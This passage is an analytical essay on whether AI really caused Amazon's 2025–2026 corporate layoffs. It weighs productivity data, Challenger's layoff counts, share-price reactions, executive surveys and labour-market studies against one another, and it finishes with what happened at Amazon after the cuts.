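| AI does the work of the 20, who find new jobs producing $50 an hour each | $101,000 | 1,000 | $101.00 | +1% |
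| The 20 had nothing useful to do, because of overhiring | $100,000 | 980 | $102.04 | +2% |
| Managers expected AI to do the work, but it can't yet, and the work stops | $98,000 | 980 | $100.00 | None |

US productivity usually grows by around 2% a year. If AI replaced 2% of workers in one year, that rate would roughly double, and economists would notice. No such acceleration has appeared, which is decent evidence against replacement on that scale.

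National productivity statistics cannot rule out that AI replaced workers on the scale of Amazon's layoffs, because the effect would be far too small to see. Roughly 160 million people work in the US. If all 30,000 of Amazon's cuts had been in the US and AI had taken over every one of those jobs, output per worker would have risen by about 0.02%. On the same assumption, the roughly 55,000 cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 would have added only about 0.03%.

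The last row of the table shows a bigger gap in the argument. Cuts made in anticipation of AI don't raise productivity until the AI works, so they could be common without showing up in the figures Oxford Economics used.

The test is also one-sided, because cutting idle employees raises output per worker as much as replacing busy ones. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, cites evidence that US productivity growth since 2021 owes more to remote work and to downsizing, including in technology, than to AI. Amazon passes the test easily, since its sales per employee rose 11%, from about $410,000 in 2024 to $455,000 in 2025. But this increase doesn't show that AI replaced its staff, because most of its employees work in warehouses, its cloud sales depend heavily on equipment, and many of the people it laid off in October were still on the payroll at the end of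 the year.

Some economists read the national figures differently. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued in the Financial Times that AI might now be showing up in them, as Fortune (2026) reported. He pointed to revised job numbers, which showed that employment was no longer growing along with economic output. If output keeps growing while employment stalls, output per worker must be rising. The economist Torsten Slok still saw AI "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", but thought the effect might follow a J-curve, in which heavy early spending hides the gains for a while. Oxford Economics had also warned that the situation could change quickly. Brynjolfsson may be right about the economy, but national productivity figures, rising or not, don't show whether AI drove Amazon's layoffs.

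### Whether the tools were ready

Forrester concluded in January that employers were passing off financially motivated cuts as AI-driven ones. It argued that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no AI system capable of doing the jobs they were cutting.

J. P. Gownder, the Forrester analyst behind much of this work, and his team spent months asking companies that announced AI-driven layoffs whether they had a mature system, running at scale, that could replace the laid-off workers. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," he later said in IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*.

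The remark sounds more like a rule of thumb than a survey result. The article does not report how many companies Gownder asked, how he chose them or what he counted as mature. If he asked ten companies at random and nine answered no, the true share of companies that would answer no could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If 90 out of 100 answered no, the range would be roughly 82% to 95%. Forrester also sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains from the message that companies are doing it badly. Still, the admissions Gownder did get are fairly believable, because a company that has publicly credited AI has little reason to tell an analyst that the AI doesn't exist.

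The inference that companies without a working AI system are cutting jobs for financial reasons is harder to defend. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that if you read past the headlines, companies are usually saying they expect AI to cover the work. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he said. Enrique Lores, then HP's chief executive, openly told investors in November 2025 that AI could allow the company to cut 6,000 positions in the coming years.

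Forrester and Cappelli have good evidence that AI had not yet replaced many of these workers. But a company can cut jobs because it expects AI to replace them, even if it has no working system yet. The answer to Gownder's question would be the same for a manager who sincerely expects a working system next year and one who is using AI as an excuse. To tell the two apart, one would want to know whether the company had a dated plan and a budget for introducing the tools, and whether it had decided on the layoffs before anyone mentioned AI.

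Job cuts made in anticipation of AI can go wrong. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that AI could replace its staff, but in May 2025 it ended an AI-driven hiring freeze so that customers could always reach a person. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports a Forrester finding that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. That is consistent with many of them having made sincere mistakes, since a company that had only used AI as an excuse would have less reason to regret trusting it.

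Gownder told The Guardian that without mature applications it could take 18 to 24 months to replace a person with AI, "if it even works". On that estimate, it would be between July 2027 and January 2028 before AI took over the work of the people Amazon cut in January 2026. Until then, other people would have to do the work, or it would not get done.

Forrester's argument was about the AI tools of January 2026, which have advanced a great deal since. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. The length was about an hour in March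 2025, and by November 2026 public models were reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Those later models could not have done anyone's work at Amazon in January. They make an executive's bet on rapid improvement look more reasonable, and they may mean that Gownder's estimate of 18 to 24 months is too long. But his estimate includes the time needed to connect a system to a company's work and check that it is reliable, which a better model would only partly shorten. If a tool fails on half of the longest tasks, someone also has to check its work to find the failures.

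This argument is hard to apply to Amazon, because Forrester was criticising companies that cited AI and Amazon had denied that AI was the reason for most of its cuts. Amazon also builds AI tools, so it was more likely than most employers to have ones that worked. IBTimes UK lists what Forrester thinks a company should have before it makes people redundant in the name of AI, including fully vetted systems in core workflows and hard data on productivity gains in specific processes. Amazon's engineers had an AI tool, Kiro, but the company's engineering leaders later acknowledged that the results that mattered were hard to measure. So in January, Amazon probably had a useful tool but lacked good evidence of how many people the tool could replace.

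### A better story for investors

Gimbel's argument about incentives comes closest to accusing anyone of dishonesty. She asked Rogelberg to imagine a chief executive telling shareholders, "I'm a really bad CEO", and admitting to having mismanaged the past few years. She said no one would do that, and that they would instead talk about a changing world and about investing to win the future. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, made a similar point to The New York Times about layoffs made before the AI is in place. In her view, they let executives present themselves as at the cutting edge and as having already found savings, which PYMNTS quotes her calling "very investor-friendly". According to TechSpot, she sees these layoffs as a strategic signal to markets.

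Oxford Economics also suspected that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was a problem such as past overhiring. N. Lee Plumb, a laid-off employee, expressed the same idea with the phrase "value story."

If executives want to keep investors' confidence, and crediting AI protects it better than admitting to overhiring or weak demand, one should expect some companies to credit AI falsely for layoffs. This also requires that outsiders be unable to check the explanation, since a false one would otherwise soon backfire.

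An incentive to credit AI for layoffs doesn't show that any particular company has done so falsely. An employer that really had replaced people with AI would be at least as keen to tell investors. Because honest and dishonest companies would both give the same explanation, hearing it gives readers little reason to change what they already believed.

Gimbel also suggested that some companies might be avoiding the subject of tariffs for fear of political consequences. If so, AI was a safe explanation politically as well as with investors. Employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 job cuts in 2025, far fewer than they blamed on AI, according to figures HCAMag cites from The Guardian.

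The speech Gimbel imagines a chief executive giving doesn't mention AI. It talks about a changing world and "rightsizing", and is surprisingly close to Galetti's memos. A company can apparently get much of the benefit of sounding modern without making a claim about AI that someone might later disprove.

But Amazon also gave the kind of explanation that Gimbel said chief executives avoid. Jassy blamed the company's fast growth when he spoke to investors in October, and Amazon admitted to overhiring in its New York filing. These admissions were mild, but Jassy still gave investors the less flattering explanation and denied the AI explanation that Gimbel and Kinder thought investors would prefer. Their argument fits Pinterest, which openly linked its cuts to AI, much better than it fits Amazon.

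### What happened to share prices

Economists can use an event study to test whether investors reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. It compares how a company's share price moves just after an announcement with how the wider market moves. There seems to be no published event study of the Amazon cuts, so the best substitute is to look at Amazon's share price on the days when important news came out.

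| Date in 2026 | News | Amazon's shares | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16,000 corporate job cuts | −0.68% | +0.2% |
| 6 February | First trading day after the annual results and the $200 billion spending forecast | −5.55% | +2.18% |

The January figures come from *After Hours Report* (2026), a market summary by Briefing.com. Amazon's shares did slightly worse than the market that day, so there is no sign that investors welcomed the layoffs. But this is a weak test, because Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026) had revealed the plan and its approximate size six days earlier, on 22 January. Galetti's memo also gave investors no AI explanation to reward.

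Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's shares rose on 31 October, three days after the first round of cuts. Jassy had told investors the previous evening that the layoffs were not really about AI. Strong quarterly results are a much simpler explanation for the rise than the layoffs, and if the layoffs helped at all, they did so without AI as the stated reason.

The reaction in February was far larger. The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Feb. 6* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to the size of the spending plan. Earnings per share had also missed forecasts, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026), so the plan may not explain the whole fall. Amazon's shares did almost eight percentage points worse than the Nasdaq that day. This supports the idea that Amazon had reason to show investors it was controlling other costs. It also suggests that if the job cuts were meant to reassure investors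 about AI spending, they weren't nearly enough.

Share-price comparisons over longer periods are even less useful, because the swings would hide any plausible effect of cutting 16,000 jobs. ConvexTrade's *Amazon (AMZN) in 2026* gives a low of $198.79 on 13 February, 18% below the price on the day of the layoffs. By the end of April the shares had climbed to $265.06.

There is better evidence about other companies. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) describes how Goldman's analysts matched recent layoff announcements with earnings reports and share prices. Most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Investors had tended to welcome restructuring layoffs in the past, but these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%. The analysts thought investors didn't believe the explanations.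 Compared with others in their industries, companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower profit growth.

Amazon matches only part of that description. Its capital spending was rising fast and it was borrowing more, but its profits were growing too. Goldman's category also includes ordinary automation and other restructuring, not only AI.

Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues looked at AI more directly, analysing hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to the AI layoffs was close to zero, and for more than half of them it was negative or close to zero. Shares in the payments company Block were an exception and jumped. This study comes closest to a proper test of the incentive argument, and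 it suggests that executives who expected investors to reward them for mentioning AI were usually wrong.

Two widely repeated figures are weak evidence that companies' shares do badly after they tie layoffs to AI. CNBC tracked 23 such companies and found that 13 were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). If each share price had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more would have fallen about a third of the time by chance. The accompanying average loss of around 25% covers only the companies whose shares fell, so it would be negative however the whole group performed. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026) pairs the CNBC count with research by the advisory firm Gartner, which found that layoffs did not improve the return on AI investments. That finding would give investors a sensible reason not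 to welcome the layoffs.

The Financial Times found a larger gap, with companies that named AI as a factor in their layoffs doing nearly 10% worse than the Nasdaq over the next 30 trading days, according to a summary by the design firm ZURB. But investors were selling software stocks in early 2026 because they feared AI-powered competitors would replace those companies, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported in late February. If many of the companies that named AI were software companies, their shares might have fallen whatever they said about their layoffs.

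These results weaken the premise that investors reward AI explanations, but the incentive argument can still hold if executives believe they do. Cappelli told Fortune that executives say what they think investors want to hear. He also described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to lift their share price but never carried out. Investors eventually noticed, and share prices stopped rising after such announcements. Investors may have caught on to AI explanations in a similar way, but more quickly.

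An average reaction of zero might also be a good result for the company, if blaming overhiring or weak demand would have led to a worse one. Nobody can observe how the same company would have fared with a different explanation, but researchers could get closer by comparing similar companies that announced similar cuts and gave different reasons.

### The case that AI did drive cuts

Hardly any economists seem to have argued in early 2026 that AI was already doing the work of the 16,000 people Amazon was cutting. Claims that AI was replacing large teams came mostly from executives talking about their own companies. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in late January that one very talented person could now complete projects that had once needed a big team. A month later, Jack Dorsey cut nearly half of Block's staff and credited "intelligence tools", even though he described 2025 as a strong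 year.

Dorsey's case is harder to dismiss than most because his company was not in trouble and had less need of an excuse. But a company can have a good year and still employ too many people, as Amazon did by its own account. Zuckerberg's remark is weaker evidence about layoffs because Meta's cuts at that point had mainly hit its virtual reality and metaverse divisions, where the company was changing its priorities. Both men also had the incentive that Gimbel and Kinder described.

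Goldman Sachs has evidence that doesn't depend entirely on executives' word. Its economists found that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than others had, according to Fortune (2025), but found no link between AI and jobs across the whole economy. A company that only wanted a good story would not need to stop hiring, so this is some evidence that AI, or the expectation of it, affected hiring decisions. The causation could also run the other way, because a company that has to stop hiring when its interest costs rise has a good reason to start talking about AI. Goldman's work on layoffs suggests that many companies were in that position.

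Ma also found that companies' announcements of AI investments and AI-related job cuts rose together. He interprets this as a strategy by managers who have spent heavily on AI, are under pressure to show a return, and can produce one quickly by cutting staff. Some of the companies he studied cut jobs before they invested, to free up money. In those cases, AI spending caused the layoffs, whether or not AI could do any of the work.

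The experts cited by Nickelsburg believed something similar about Amazon. The sceptics' arguments challenge this explanation least. Girotra and Forrester asked whether AI could do the work, and Oxford Economics asked whether it already was, but a company could cut jobs to help pay for data centres even if neither were true. The better objection, based on Amazon's accounts, is that 30,000 salaries would cover only a small part of the cost of the data centres.

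## What national job data and surveys of executives show

The most widely quoted figure for AI job losses in the US in 2025 is 54,836, or 4.5% of the 1,206,374 job cuts that employers announced that year. It comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). People who think AI is replacing workers point out how fast the number has grown since, while sceptics such as Oxford Economics point out how small it was. The figure depends on what employers chose to say about the cuts, but both sides treat it as a measure of what caused them.

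### How Challenger sorts job cuts

Challenger counts corporate layoff announcements, using data from state labour departments, according to CME Group (2026). It then sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) warns that the resulting figures do not independently measure what drove each cut.

Each job seems to be counted under only one reason, since the numbers listed under the various reasons in October 2025 and January 2026 add up exactly to each month's total. This is a problem when a layoff has several causes. In the imaginary team of ten, all four cuts could count as AI-attributed, or none, depending on what the director announced. Several other headings are also vague. "Restructuring", "cost-cutting" and "market and economic conditions" could each describe a company that cut staff to help pay for data centres.

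The AI total may be too low for other reasons. In 2025, Challenger put 20,219 cuts under "technological update (possibly AI)", and employers gave no reason for another 21,918. If AI caused all the cuts in the technological update category, its share of the year's cuts would rise from 4.5% to 6.2%.

Goldman Sachs found a higher share than Challenger did. According to Fortune, it examined third-quarter 2025 earnings commentary from nearly all S&P 500 companies, and just over 15% of the layoffs the companies discussed were related to AI. The difference isn't surprising, because Challenger's 2025 total includes almost 294,000 cuts linked to the federal government's cost-cutting drive. Like Challenger's figure, Goldman's relies on companies' own explanations.

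### How the count treated Amazon

Employers attributed 7,624 job cuts to AI in January 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026). Amazon's 16,000 corporate cuts exceed that total, so they can't all have been included in it, and probably none were. Dow had tied its 4,500 cuts to AI and automation. If Challenger counted those as AI-attributed, all other employers, including Pinterest, accounted for the remaining 3,124.

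In the same report, Andy Challenger noted that Jassy had said AI would lead to job cuts, but thought this cut looked "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology". He follows layoffs closely, so his opinion deserves some weight. But Amazon itself had given the same reasons, so he may simply have believed the company.

It is less clear how Challenger classed the 14,000 cuts that Amazon announced in October. The table compares the main reasons for job cuts in October with those in January. The October data come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025).

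| Reason | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | 50,437 | 3,832 |
| Artificial intelligence | 31,039 | 7,624 |
| Market and economic conditions | 21,104 | 28,392 |
| Closing | 16,739 | 12,738 |
| Restructuring | 7,588 | 20,044 |
| Contract loss | 1,185 | 30,784 |
| *Amazon's corporate cuts, for comparison* | *14,000* | *16,000* |

If Challenger assigned each round of Amazon's layoffs to a single reason, it probably gave different reasons for the two rounds, even though they look like parts of one plan. In January, the only realistic choices were restructuring and market conditions, because UPS's 30,000 cuts seem to account for nearly all the cuts attributed to contract losses. Restructuring is more likely, since the report describes Amazon as restructuring its layers of management. But in October, the total for restructuring was smaller than Amazon's cuts, so Challenger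 would have had to count them under another reason.

One possible explanation is that Galetti mentioned AI in her October memo but not in January's. If the October layoffs were counted under AI, they made up 45% of that month's AI-attributed cuts and about a quarter of the AI-attributed total for 2025. A widely quoted national statistic would then depend heavily on one memo passage that Amazon's spokesperson qualified the same day. But the layoffs could instead have been counted under cost-cutting or market conditions, since both categories were large enough to include them.

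Challenger also seems to have counted Amazon's cuts abroad as American ones. It lists layoffs by where they happen or by the company's headquarters, and it reported 19,526 for Washington state in January. State notices for Amazon's January round covered only 2,198 people in Washington. Challenger's Washington figure is hard to explain unless it assigned most or all of Amazon's 16,000 cuts to the state because the company is based there.

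### The rise in AI-attributed cuts during 2026

Employers blamed AI for far more job cuts after January. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 job cuts for the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from the same period of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of those cuts, about 21%, to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

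| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The increase from 4.5% to 21% is slightly misleading, because the federal cuts made the 2025 total unusually large. Without them, AI's share that year would have been about 6%. But the number of AI-attributed cuts also rose 160% compared with the first eleven months of 2025, so the smaller total explains only part of the change.

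The monthly swings are a better reason for caution, since AI can't have been replacing 30 times as many workers in May as in October. A few big announcements can determine a month's figure, and some of them cover several years. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut 20% to 30% of the jobs in its supply operations by 2030, partly because of AI, as Human Resources Director reported. The company is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger therefore seems to have counted years of planned reductions at once. Many of these must be anticipatory cuts, based on AI that isn't in use yet.

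The yearly rise could mean that AI was replacing more people, which is plausible given how quickly the tools improved. It could also mean that employers had become more comfortable naming AI as a reason for cuts, or that more of them were cutting jobs to pay for it. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), which gives the June figures, Andy Challenger said technology companies were restructuring around AI, both automating roles and moving budgets toward new capabilities.

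Employers attributed about 94,000 job cuts to AI between February and June, twelve times as many as in January. These came too late to be much evidence about Amazon, which had probably settled the scale of its own cuts by the previous autumn.

### Whether exposed jobs are disappearing

Researchers can check whether people are losing the kinds of jobs AI could do, without relying on employers' explanations. They call a job "exposed" if AI could perform or speed up many of its tasks, whether or not anyone uses AI for them.

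The Yale Budget Lab, which Martha Gimbel runs, did this with researchers at the Brookings Institution. Their first measure is the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. They compare the mix in two periods using a dissimilarity index, which is the sum of the changes in each occupation's share, counting falls as positive, divided by two.

Suppose 50% of workers are in offices, 30% in shops and 20% in transport. If the shares later become 46%, 32% and 22%, they have changed by 4, 2 and 2 percentage points, so the index is 4%. This means 4% of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix.

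Rogelberg reported that the mix of US jobs has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but not fast enough to suggest a massive shift. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* adds that the change largely followed trends that began before generative AI.

The lab's other main measure looks at the unemployed. If AI were pushing many people out of exposed jobs, more of the unemployed should come from those jobs, or people from those jobs should take longer to find work. But people from highly exposed jobs had been staying unemployed for about as long as before, and NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the researchers found no pattern of rising AI exposure among the unemployed.

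Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later study by the Yale researchers, from 2026, which also found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. They got a similar result in a follow-up study that allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. In October 2026, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that she was not seeing AI replace workers en masse.

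This is good evidence against mass replacement, but the measures can miss some effects. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation, so the lab can't easily tell whether AI is to blame. The occupational mix also stays the same if companies employ fewer junior programmers and more senior ones.

Rogelberg wrote that the lab's report suggested Amazon's explanation of its layoffs had some merit. But the report can't have covered the January round, because the 90-day notice period meant that few of the people affected would have appeared in unemployment figures before about the end of April.

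### Goldman Sachs's estimate of net job losses

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* (April 2026) reports a small national effect. It estimated that AI had reduced monthly payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. It found job losses in occupations where AI is likely to substitute for workers and partly offsetting gains in those where AI is more likely to help them.

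By late May, Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, has given a range of 10,000 to 15,000, according to the Miami Herald. He said the losses were concentrated in technology, management consulting and graphic design.

Goldman's April estimate isn't comparable to Amazon's January round, though the two numbers happen to be equal. Goldman estimated the net effect on the whole country, after subtracting the jobs that AI helped to create. Challenger's count doesn't confirm Goldman's estimates either, although its average of about 12,900 AI-attributed cuts a month through November 2026 is within Briggs's range. Challenger counts announced cuts, including some for future years and apparently for other countries, and doesn't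 subtract any new jobs.

Goldman's estimate also depends on separating AI from everything else that affected the same occupations. In later research, reported in Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*, Goldman found that job openings had generally grown more slowly since 2022 in industries more exposed to AI. Employment had fallen below its historical trend in call centres, software publishing, consulting and advertising. But the pandemic hiring boom also ended in 2022 and interest rates rose sharply, so a software company that had overhired would show the same pattern without using any AI.

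### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of an effect on particular workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then divides them into five groups.

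The data show no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

By contrast, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left 89 young workers in exposed jobs for every 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

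Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have several reasons to suspect AI. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so overhiring in tech doesn't fully explain it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

But the researchers describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

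The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises other researchers' reasons for doubt. Humlum and Vestergaard saw similar patterns by age in Denmark, but found that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, we would expect firms that encouraged its use to change more, though this isn't conclusive because employees often use AI without being encouraged. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the falling share of junior hires in exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still saw a gap after controlling for remote work.

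I think AI probably accounts for some of the gap, though it is hard to say how much.

The effect also seems to come mostly through hiring. Companies hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and the researchers found little sign that companies were dismissing more of them.

If AI caused Amazon's layoffs, they were unusual. The clearest national sign of AI's effect is a shortage of openings for beginners, but Amazon dismissed existing employees, apparently including many managers and experienced engineers. The shortage fits Jassy's June 2025 forecast better than the layoffs, because a corporate workforce can shrink for years through unfilled junior posts. If AI has reduced employment at Amazon, some of the reduction may be in jobs the company never advertised.

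### Why Amazon would be invisible in national data

On Goldman's podcast, Briggs said that 9% of workers would be 15 million people, according to the Miami Herald, which implies a US workforce of about 167 million. Amazon's 16,000 January cuts equal 0.0096% of that workforce, and both rounds of cuts together equal 0.018%. Both percentages overstate the US share because some of the jobs were in other countries.

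Amazon's January round was too small to noticeably move the national unemployment rate, which the government publishes to one decimal place. A change of 0.1 percentage points is about 167,000 people, more than ten times the 16,000 in that round. The Yale lab's dissimilarity index would have risen by only about 0.01 percentage points even if all 16,000 had been American software engineers who switched to another occupation.

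Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Blumenfeld, which is about 0.1% of the workforce. Even if AI caused all of them, the national figures might not show an obvious break, especially if most of the people soon found other work.

Stable national data can't rule out AI as the cause of Amazon's cuts. They do show that replacing workers with AI was uncommon among employers in general, which makes it less likely as a starting assumption. But Amazon builds AI tools, presses its staff to use them and employs many software engineers, so it would probably replace workers earlier than most companies. The national figures should therefore count for less at Amazon than at a supermarket chain, for example.

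### What executives said in surveys

Surveys can capture motives that don't appear in job data. The best known is from Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, which Harvard Business Review published the day after Amazon's January announcement. It found that 60% of executives had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had introduced. The sample was 1,006 executives worldwide, according to Custers in *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired*, so the percentages represent about 600 and 20 people.

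The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Goldman put AI adoption across major developed economies at about 15% to 20%, and employers cited AI for fewer than 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. Perhaps the survey mostly reached large companies that were already interested in AI. Some executives may also have counted a few vacancies they left unfilled, which wouldn't appear in a layoff announcement.

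The difference between the two answers is more believable than either number. The 2% covers only large cuts, but smaller ones probably wouldn't close the whole gap. Executives also have little reason to admit that they cut jobs before the AI was ready, since it makes them look hasty. Davenport and Srinivasan advised leaders against such cuts in a report described in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

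Rogelberg cites a finding by the consulting firm PwC that 56% of companies were getting "nothing out of" AI. Such a company could cut jobs in anticipation of AI, or to fund it, but it could hardly claim that AI had already replaced anyone.

Gartner surveyed executives at large enterprises in late 2025. According to a CIO.com article reposted on longform.social, 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce after launching automation projects, usually by between 1% and 15%. Companies with significant returns from automation had cut staff at about the same pace as those with modest or negative returns.

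If companies were cutting jobs mainly because AI was doing the work, those with the best returns on AI would probably have cut more. No such pattern appeared, which suggests that many of the layoffs came from expectations, budget pressure or something unrelated to AI. This isn't proof, because return on investment also depends on what the automation cost, and a company could replace many people with an expensive system and still lose money.

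The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Harvard Business Review's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* describes the companies as ones introducing "autonomous business capabilities", so they don't represent employers in general. Large companies also cut some jobs in most years, so a reduction that followed an automation project wasn't necessarily caused by it.

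A widely quoted poll of hiring managers comes closest to addressing AI-washing directly. 59% of those polled said they stressed AI when explaining cuts because it sounded better than the alternatives. But managers can stress AI without inventing its role. For example, a manager who cut two jobs because of AI and two because of overhiring could truthfully mention only the first two. Hiring managers also don't usually write the layoff announcements of companies as large as Amazon.

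These surveys cover employers in general and don't show what Amazon's executives were thinking. But they suggest that if AI contributed to the 30,000 cuts, it was more likely because managers expected AI to take over work than because it had already done so. Jassy's June 2025 memo fits this explanation.

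## What happened at Amazon after the cuts

If AI was already doing the work of the people Amazon laid off in January 2026, the company should have managed without them and without giving their colleagues more work. The other explanations for the cuts imply different outcomes, so the ten months that followed are a rough test of all the explanations.

| Why Amazon cut the jobs | What happens to the work | What happens to the jobs | Later cuts |
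|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI does it, with no extra load on colleagues | They don't return | Continue as AI improves |
| Anticipatory cut, made too early | Colleagues absorb it, or it slips | Some return | Pause until AI catches up |
| Overhiring | Little of it is missed | They don't return | Stop once the excess has gone |
| Cut to fund AI | Colleagues absorb it, or it stops | They return only if money allows | Continue as capital spending rises |

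If Amazon made the cuts to remove management layers, the results should look much like those of correcting overhiring, except that decisions should also get faster. Jassy told shareholders in April that decisions had become faster, but outsiders can't check this.

If a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to take over the work, and that expectation proves right, the remaining employees are stretched for some months until AI takes over. By the end of the year, the result looks the same as if AI had replaced the workers at the time of the cut.

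### Higher sales and an unknown headcount

Amazon's output held up. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $181.5 billion for the first quarter, and its later results bring the total for the first nine months to $584.0 billion, up 16% from a year earlier, compared with 12% growth in 2025. Operating income for those nine months was $79.5 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025.

Those results are compatible with every row of the table. Sales in any one year depend mostly on warehouses, data centres and products that already exist, so a company can lose a lot of office staff before customers notice. Amazon's third-quarter figures show that about 60% of its sales growth came from its cloud business, although an earlier Prime Day inflates that share. Demand for cloud services exceeded what Amazon could supply. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*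 (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending would not provide enough capacity for the year. Any damage from the layoffs may be to products that were due in 2027 or 2028.

Amazon has not updated its count of corporate employees since early 2023. *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a CNBC estimate that the layoffs since 2022 come to about 16% of the corporate workforce. That implies a base of roughly 356,000 people, so CNBC seems to have used the 2023 figure.

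Warehouse hiring obscures any change in corporate jobs in Amazon's total headcount. A regional count of corporate workers could be more useful. The Spokesman-Review put Amazon's corporate workforce in the Seattle area at about 67,000 in January, and a comparable figure for the end of 2026 would show whether the jobs there had come back.

There seem to be no reports of Amazon rehiring large numbers of the people it laid off. Stanciuc said in July that job searches that once took four months were taking 12 to 18 months, which would be a little odd if one of the largest technology employers were rehiring many of its former employees. But Forrester had predicted that employers would reverse AI-related layoffs quietly. Amazon would have no reason to announce that it had refilled a job under a new title or in a country with lower salaries, and there seems to be no public count of its corporate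 jobs by country. The lack of reported rehiring is therefore only weak evidence that Amazon didn't cut too early.

### More work for those who stayed

Employees who kept their jobs told CNBC that their workloads were rising and their work-life balance was getting worse, according to Stanciuc. According to Shopifreaks' *Business Insider interviewed 12 Amazon employees* (2026), a summary of April interviews with current and former staff, the layoffs had affected interviewees more than any other recent change at the company, and those who remained were anxious and faced stricter performance reviews.

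The two rounds removed about 8.6% of corporate jobs, based on Amazon's last public headcount. If the total amount of work had stayed the same, each remaining employee would have had about 9% more of it, and Amazon's business was growing. Workloads would have stayed flat only if most of the work done in the eliminated jobs was unnecessary or if AI was doing it. The complaints about extra work therefore count against both overhiring and replacement by AI as a full explanation. They fit better with cuts made too early or cuts made to fund AI.

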